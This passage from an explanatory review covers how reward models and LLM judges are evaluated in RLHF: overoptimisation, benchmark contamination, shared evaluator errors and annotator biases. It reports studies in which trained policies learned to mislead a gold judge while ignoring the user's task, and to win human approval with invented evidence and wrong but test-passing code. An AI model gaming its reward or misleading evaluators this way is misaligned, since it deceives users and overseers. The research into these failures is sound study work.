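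The same thing happens during policy training, which makes high-scoring answers more common and so produces more invented references. Drawing more answers also raises the chance that one of them exploits a fault in the reward model. On PPE's coding benchmark, many reward models picked worse answers once there were enough candidates. The weakest topics may have predicted the Arena ratings well because a policy can exploit a reward model wherever it is weak.

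A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still barely change the policy during training. According to Malik and colleagues' summary of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), success depends on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary among the policy's own answers to a prompt. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise an answer's probability according to how far its reward lies above the average for that prompt. If all the rewards are nearly the same, the policy changes very little.

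Suppose the policy writes each of the student's two possible emails half the time. One reward model scores the polite email 1 point higher, and another scores it 0.01 points higher. Both rank the pair correctly, so their accuracy is the same. But the polite email's reward is 0.5 above average under the first model and 0.005 above average under the second, so the second model's initial push towards it is 100 times weaker. With β at 0.1, the best possible policy writes the polite email more than 99.99% of the time under the first model and 52.5% of the time under the second. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards for each prompt, which reduces this difference but can magnify meaningless variations in the scores.

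Benchmarks can easily miss this weakness because a strong model's answer is often simple to tell from a weak model's, while a policy's own answers tend to be similar. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares several accuracy measures and finds that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less useful than the others for predicting which reward model gave the better policy, and that the correlation was even negative.

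Which reward model is better can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models that reason before they grade, and rated the resulting policies with a gold judge, whose ratings the experiment treated as the truth. With a grader trained for the job, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same grader, the policy's rating was 542 at that step. A single accuracy figure for each grader could not predict this reversal.

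### Judges that agree overall and choose badly

Developers often check an LLM judge by having it score many answers and calculating the correlation between its scores and reference scores. The correlation can be high even if the judge can't tell apart good answers to the same question.

Suppose four answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and four answers to a hard question have 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives every answer to the easy question 80 points and every answer to the hard one 30. Across all eight answers, the correlation between its scores and the true qualities is 0.96. But because all four answers to each question get the same score, best-of-4 picks among them at random. Its picks average 0.55 in quality, while perfect picks would average 0.65.

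Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem with GPT-5 as the judge. For each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100. The overall correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but this fell to 0.27 after Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Its choices captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

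Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers directly on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. However, 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer raised the 61% figure, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four answers.

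Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project without checking them against new human judgements. Two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions, so some of the differences between answers were probably small. He tested only selection and did not train any policies. His advice to report how well a judge chooses within each prompt still follows from the arithmetic, whatever the exact size of the effect.

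RewardBench and its successors mostly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt, but easy pairs can still inflate their average scores. Several reward models in the original RewardBench paper scored above 97% on the basic chat pairs and below 66% on the hard ones.

### Overlap between training data and test prompts

A benchmark score is also less meaningful if the reward model was trained on the test's questions. Liu and colleagues trained their Skywork reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and the larger model ranked first on RewardBench. While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The team suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and had reproduced them.

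Liu and colleagues used the RewardBench team's script to check for overlap. The script looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words that appear in both the training prompts and the RewardBench prompts. It flagged 5,402 training prompts, which matched 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the test. Other public datasets had the same problem. In Preference 700K, which many developers use to train reward models, the script flagged 15,349 prompts, which matched 800 RewardBench prompts.

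The team removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the rest as version 0.2. The script still found 445 matching prompts from other sources. The smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 after retraining on the new version, and the larger model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference.

If the models had benefited from the overlap, removing it should have lowered their scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs trained preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's labels. A shared prompt doesn't reveal the label, because the answers in the training pair can be different. But the team also used a validation set to decide when to stop the second round of training, so removing the pairs may not explain the whole change in scores. A search for matching words also misses rephrased questions.

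Developers can fit a reward model to a benchmark without copying any of its prompts. Liu and colleagues compared eight training formulas by their RewardBench scores and kept the one with the highest average. By filtering the data further, they raised the larger model's score to 96.8, but they did not release that version because they could not tell whether it was a better reward model or had overfitted to the test. Malik and colleagues suspect that such tuning is common because scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less well among other developers' reward models than among those Malik and colleagues had trained.

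## Why an evaluation cannot detect errors it shares with the reward

Removing overlapping prompts keeps a reward model from learning the test questions, but it does not remove errors that the reward and the evaluation share. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often liked answers with broken web addresses. If a developer uses crowdworkers with this preference for both training and testing, a policy can do well in the evaluation partly by inventing such addresses.

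### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each answer to a prompt has a true quality q, which the reward and the evaluation both measure with errors:

reward = q + s + t

evaluation = q + s + v

Here s is the shared error, such as undeserved credit for a broken web address, t is an error that affects only the reward, and v is an error that affects only the evaluation. The four quantities q, s, t and v are independent, average zero and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Their variance, which measures how widely they differ between answers, is 1 for q and 0.5 for each error.

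The reward then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the answer that best-of-16 selects has a reward about 2.50 above average. When independent normal quantities add up to a high total, each contributes in proportion to its variance. Quality therefore contributes half of the 2.50, or 1.25, while s and t contribute about 0.62 each.

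The evaluation measures a gain of q + s, which is 1.87. Its own error v adds nothing on average, because the selection did not depend on it. Over 1,000 prompts, v would typically move the average by only about 0.02. The shared error does not average out, because the selection favoured answers with a high s. The developer thus measures a gain 50% larger than the true one. In general,

measured gain = true gain × (1 + variance of s / variance of q)

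The ratio of the measured gain to the true gain stays the same however many answers the developer draws, so the difference between them widens as the gains grow. With 1,000 answers per prompt, the true gain is 2.29 and the measured gain is 3.44.

More test prompts would not reveal the problem. Suppose q had a variance of 1.5 instead, with no shared error. The reward and the evaluation would each have the same variance as before, and their correlation would still be 0.75. Every pattern in the two sets of scores would be the same, but the true gain would be 1.87. A developer with only these scores cannot tell which case applies.

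For the same reason, close agreement between reward and evaluation can be good or bad. Developers want them to agree about q, and only agreement about s does harm. Distinguishing the two kinds of agreement requires a measurement that doesn't contain s, such as a check of whether the web addresses work.

Shared error can also lead a developer to choose the wrong reward model. Suppose a second reward model has an error with a variance of 0.7, none of it shared with the evaluation. Best-of-16 with this model gives a true gain of 1.35, compared with 1.25 for the first model. But the evaluation measures a gain of 1.35 for the second model and 1.87 for the first, so the developer picks the first.

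### When harder optimisation lowers quality

In the illustration, scores become inflated but quality never falls, because a higher reward always goes with a higher expected quality. In practice, optimising harder can make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this decline at OpenAI. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold judge to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold judge.

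As the optimisation went on, the gold judge's scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward models' scores kept rising for longer. The researchers described the gold scores with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model:

gold reward = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

gold reward = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

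The coefficient α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces them. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty in training.) Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model.

In an invented example of best-of-n with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to about 1,400 answers per prompt and the return to zero to about 200 billion. With 16 answers, d is about 1.35 and the gold reward is 0.99, or 79% of the peak. A developer who draws 16 answers is therefore unlikely to see the gold reward fall in this example.

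Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model than best-of-n can, because each step changes the policy that the previous step produced. It also takes more KL divergence to reach the same gain or decline, so a given d represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. In the researchers' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not give a better gold score at the same distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

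Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the general shape is stronger than the evidence for the exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a formula for its effect.

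Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra text has stopped helping. They also prove that independent normal noise like t cannot cause the fall by itself, because with only such noise the expected gold reward always rises with the reward model's score.

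Refitting the reward model during training should delay the fall in gold reward. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, using k reward models in turn over the same total distance adds βd log k to the final gold reward. For example, when α is 1, β is 0.2 and d is 10, the gold reward is 5.4 with one reward model and 8.6 with five. The researchers made these two assumptions but did not test them.

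This gain, like all the others in the experiment, is in the scores of the gold judge, which both supplied the training labels and graded the policies. In the illustration's terms, the gold judge measures q + s, so the experiment can detect t but not s. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. People may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and the researchers cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Refitting to new labels from the same source would repeat such errors.

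### Two reward models from the same annotators

Developers have no gold judge for real preferences, but they can hold back some of their data. Bai and colleagues split Anthropic's preference data in half and fitted separate reward models to each half. They trained policies against models from the first half and scored the results with models from the second. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave clearly higher scores than the held-out one, which showed that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

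This test needs no new human judgements, and a developer can use it to tell when to stop training. But it detects only errors that the two reward models don't share. If both models in the illustration have the shared error s and each also has an independent error, best-of-16 raises the training model's score by 2.50 and the held-out model's by 1.87. The difference of 0.62 comes from the training model's independent error. Both scores also include 0.62 from s, which comparing them can't detect.

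The reward models trained on Anthropic's two halves could share errors for more than one reason. The same crowdworkers supplied both halves, and about 20 of them accounted for roughly 80% of the data. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons. Some of this disagreement must come from random mistakes, but any preference the main crowdworkers shared would appear in both halves. Both sets of reward models also came from the same family of language models. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are not conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in the same way.

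One of their test questions, about how the US presidential election works, shows what such a failure could look like. Anthropic's reward models scored a detailed answer with subtle errors much higher than an admission of not knowing. The researchers had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. A second reward model fitted to the same people's choices could easily make the same mistake. However, a lack of fact-checking may not be the whole explanation, because researchers wrote the wrong answer themselves and it may have looked unlike the model-written answers in the training data.

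### Policies that misled the gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can exploit an error in the gold judge itself. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, repeated the basic design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

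Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out an analysis first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to make their scores more accurate. They used each judge to train policies based on three small language models for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

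With the non-reasoning judges, overoptimisation was easy to see. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges led to a higher peak in the gold judge's scores and a later fall, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Policies trained with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed much better. Their gold scores, which served as the experiment's ground truth, rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly to a high level.

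When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write text that misled the judge about what the task required and how well the answer met it, without doing what the user asked. In one policy, all of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. The researchers had already added rules against manipulative answers to the judge's instructions after seeing some in early trials. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

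The misleading answers also worked on a different evaluation, Arena-Hard-V2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge, GPT-4.1, saw different prompts and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, slightly more than the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and less than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder, less literary prompts, it scored only 39.1%, while o3 scored 86.8%.

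Training with a judge that compares pairs of answers made the problem worse. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. Its answers again misled GPT-4.1, which tended to treat requirements the policy had made up as if they came from the user.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict which of these outcomes followed. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

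| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation of the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation of the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through misleading answers |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation of the gold judge | 89.3 | High, through misleading answers |

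The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judges did, yet only the policies trained with the smaller judge misled the gold judge. The reason seems to be that the smaller judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The amount of reasoning also mattered. When the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on analyses averaging 43 or 200 tokens (pieces of words) instead of about 980, the resulting policies did not score as high with the gold judge.

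A plausible explanation is that imitation replaced the training judge's own errors with the gold judge's. In the illustration, removing t makes the reward and the evaluation rise by the same amount, 2.16, while quality rises by 1.44. Quality is then higher than with t present, but the two scores no longer diverge, so the developer gets no warning. The real case was worse because the policies produced answers that both judges scored highly but that were useless to the user.

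The experiment shows that a shared weakness can hide a complete failure, but not how often this happens. Only the Llama-based policies did so well on Arena-Hard-V2, and the researchers suspect that the choice of starting model explains this. They did not have people rate the policies' answers. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have detected the pattern, just as it might avoid preference leakage. A developer who read a few dozen answers would probably have noticed the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that relying on a single judge or benchmark is risky, even when the judge is a strong model.

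### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Once developers find a bias, they usually try to remove it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training can then exploit a different bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. They ran the training four times at each of three settings, which ranged from no penalty to 8 points per 100 tokens.

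The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so ordinary training with this reward model does not explain the changes.

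The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges add words, and that reward models respond to how confident an answer sounds. Their result comes from one small policy and one reward model, but it is consistent with the 2024 work on DPO, where correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Correcting one error in a reward model can make its scoring worse. Suppose a reward model gives one undeserved point for length and another for sounding certain. A long, careful, correct answer gets the first point and a short, confident, wrong answer gets the second, so the two tie. If the developer removes only the point for length, the wrong answer leads by one point.

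The damage depends on the starting model. Suppose the KL penalty has weight 1. If the starting model writes the wrong answer 1% of the time, the best possible policy under the corrected reward writes it 2.7% of the time. If the starting model writes it 30% of the time, that policy writes it 54% of the time. A test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because the answers don't depend on the starting model.

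Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this point about audits, by which they mean tests of a reward model on fixed data. They keep the reward model, the correction, the true quality of every answer and the audit data the same, and vary only the starting model. They then construct four cases with identical audit results:

- Quality improves, and no other bias changes.
- Quality improves, but another bias changes too.
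- Quality fails to improve, and another bias changes.
- Quality falls without a change in any other bias.

No accuracy score, win rate or other statistic computed from the audit data can distinguish these cases. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the audit would not help, because the trained policy writes different answers. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that fixed tests are useless for other purposes, such as finding plainly bad reward models.

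The researchers found signs of the same problem in published corrections. One method estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts the estimate. On prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

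Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although two of these declines appeared only in the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported that the resulting policies gave better answers, but did not report enough about other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 did not measure how the quality of the policies' answers changed.

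A second proof shows that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both the true quality of their answers and every other bias on a chosen list. This requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is often missing for open-ended answers, and it covers only the biases on the list. The policy trained with the length penalty would have passed a check of length, sycophancy and multiple-choice accuracy, because its answers were shorter and the other two measures showed no significant change.

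## The same human preferences in training and testing

Developers often use the same annotators to label the training pairs and judge the finished model, or hire new judges the same way they hired the annotators. Judges who are hired and managed the same way tend to overlook the same things.

### How annotators come to think alike

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor. It tested applicants on how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they spotted harmful text. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the screening also measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers. Applicants whose idea of quality differed from the researchers' were therefore less likely to judge either the training pairs or the final answers.

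OpenAI then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Suppose a contractor asks there whether unrequested advice makes an answer more helpful, and a researcher says yes. Everyone in the room now has the same rule, which affects both the training labels and the test comparisons.

Working conditions also affect annotators' judgments. Annotators can't check a date if they can't search the web, and they won't read all of a long document in three minutes. They also usually judge answers to other people's prompts. OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what each customer had wanted, so if the contractors shared a misunderstanding of customers, it could affect both the reward and the test.

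### InstructGPT's held-out annotators

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the annotators who trained it. They hired a separate, held-out group who supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. The held-out annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and the training annotators did so 72.6% of the time.

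The researchers also divided the training annotators into five groups. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices and 72.4% of the choices of the groups they were trained on.

A drop of 2.8 points is small. If the reward models had mostly learned individual annotators' quirks, they would have been much worse at predicting the preferences of people they had no data from. The two checks are good evidence that InstructGPT's win rates did not come from overfitting to individual annotators.

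These tests are much weaker evidence about errors that the whole labour pool shares. The held-out annotators skipped the screening test but came from the same vendors. The five groups of annotators had all passed the same screening test and worked on the same project. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out shared errors either, since they may all make the same one. Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out test preliminary, and they describe InstructGPT as aligned to a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves.

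### Confident answers hide factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for errors that most annotators miss. They hired native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific, a site for paid online tasks. Some workers marked ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Others rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these ratings the most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

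The researchers then had models write answers with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, and they themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

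Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone causes high ratings. The researchers also served as the experts in their own experiment, which is not ideal. But different groups of workers rated quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness, so the pattern did not come from one group's habits. A developer who replaced one set of Prolific workers with another would probably miss the same errors.

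Models may learn this preference for assertive answers during training. Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with equal quality ratings. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single model that differed from the others in many ways.

### Agreement with the user

Annotators may also reward answers for agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at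 most about 6%, but agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The researchers also tested replies to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false reply as the best of 4,096. Even so, the human judges became less reliable on the kinds of question where the reward model also did worst, so a human evaluation would do little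 to catch the reward model's errors there.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Meta, narrows the claim that annotators prefer answers that agree with the user. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so the researchers had a language model grade both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. On 299 test items, the model's grades matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table covers Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from five countries. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

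| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Factual, valid | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Usually, the two answers agreed with the user equally. On moral and interpersonal questions, Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement much less when the user's claim was invalid than when it was contested. Arena voters favoured agreement in both cases, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the answer that agreed less when the claim was invalid. A general liking for flattery does not explain these differences.

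Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute them partly to the annotators' roles. Anthropic's workers judged as if they had written the requests, Arena voters judged answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment participants chose among answers in a project about values. The collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of role. Several of the researchers had worked on Community Alignment, although it also had the smallest overall gap with two other graders.

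A model can become sycophantic even if the preference data rarely favours a false claim. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines data in which answers that endorsed a user's false premise won only 10.6% of the time against answers that did not. Training on this data still increased sycophantic agreement, so better annotators would not remove every source of the problem.

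### Approval can rise without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares people's approval of a model's answers with the answers' correctness, before and after training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had already established the correct answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs, which the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests per problem.

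For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they imitated their own evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The researchers then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. The table shows how approval changed and how often evaluators accepted wrong answers. These false-approval rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

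| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the reading model defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The coding model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

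The judgements used for the reading rewards came from people in other projects. The evaluation therefore used different people, but this did not expose the problem. Reading a few samples might not have exposed it either because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers can be misled by the same arguments.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the experiment represents ordinary human-feedback training. They found that the code cut the texts, which average about 5,000 tokens, to 482. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the text at all. A policy trained this way can learn to sound right but has little chance to learn the right answers.

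Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and repeated the training with the Arena-based reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment, or the programming experiment, in which the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

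A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the text from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead, and the figures in the table are probably larger than a well-run process would produce. But the result is still a warning about evaluation, because human approval rose on the reading questions even though the training had a serious fault. Without answers from people who worked with no time limit, the developers could not have seen that the model had not improved.

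### Tastes and mistakes

Even if the purpose of human-feedback training is to satisfy human preferences, those preferences can be wrong when they depend on whether an answer is correct. Most people who approve a program would withdraw their approval after watching it fail. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment were trying to identify correct answers and earned more money when they succeeded. Matters of taste are different, because no fact can correct someone who prefers a warm tone to a dry one.

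A developer can separate taste from mistakes by giving the same people more time or the relevant facts and asking them again. If they keep their preference, it is reasonable to treat it as taste and train towards it. If they withdraw it, the first judgement was a mistake, and training towards it gives people answers they don't want. One choice can involve both taste and a mistake, since people may enjoy a confident tone but not want it to keep them from noticing a wrong date.

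*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a rating task that gives raters some of the facts they would otherwise lack. Raters search the web, sometimes with an AI fact-checking assistant, then label each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. But under the instructions, an opinion also counts as accurate if it is "reasonable and widely held", so popular opinion can still affect a factual judgement.

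It is unclear how many ordinary preferences people would withdraw. Hosking and colleagues compared their own judgements with those of crowdworkers, and Wen and colleagues compared evaluators under time pressure with different people who had no time limit, so differences in skill or effort could explain part of the gap in both cases. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 result described earlier, annotators who could search gave more useful training labels, which suggests that access to facts does change judgements.

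### What averaging hides

When people's tastes really differ, a developer has to decide whose preferences the reward should represent. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, different interpretations or different values, as well as from the noise that a standard reward model assumes.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of annotators always choose the secular reply and 40% always choose the religious one.

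Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the secular reply gets 0.41 points more reward. If the starting model writes both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the best possible policy writes the secular reply 98% of the time. The developer then compares the new policy with the starting model, counting identical replies as half a win.

| Group | Gets its preferred reply before training | Gets it after training | New policy's win rate |
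|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers secular reply (60%) | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Prefers religious reply (40%) | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 55% |

40% of people now almost never get the reply they want, but the results still look like success. The average reward has risen, the reward model ranks the more popular reply first, and the overall win rate is above 50%. With β at 1, the policy would have written the secular reply 60% of the time, matching its share of the votes.

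Recruiting thousands more annotators from the same pool would give the same 55%. If the actual users were split the other way, with 60% preferring the religious reply, the new policy's win rate among them would be only 45%. A developer who relied on the annotators' 55% would release a model that was worse for its users.

Researchers can measure such differences if they know who made each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records the ratings of 1,500 English-speaking participants from 75 countries, including samples that match the censuses of the United Kingdom and the United States. It links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

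*MixDPO* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with DPO on PRISM, matched people's preferences far better than average at some education levels and far worse at others. The groups with the worst match had supplied fewer comparisons, so they had little effect on the overall average. The same pattern appeared with Community Alignment. Averages for small groups are less certain but still worth reporting.

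Human evaluations have the same problem. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares how people of different ages, ethnicities and political affiliations rank models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each group casts only part of the votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from the same project and lists 14,266 from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another. A ranking that counts every vote equally would therefore reflect the larger group's preferences far more than the smaller group's.

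Collecting more judgements from people with unusual views may not be enough to predict their opinions well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict each annotator's opinions separately. The models were more accurate for annotators who agreed with others, but accuracy did not vary significantly with the number of judgements an annotator had supplied. These findings are correlations, so they can't establish what would happen if a developer collected more data from a particular person.

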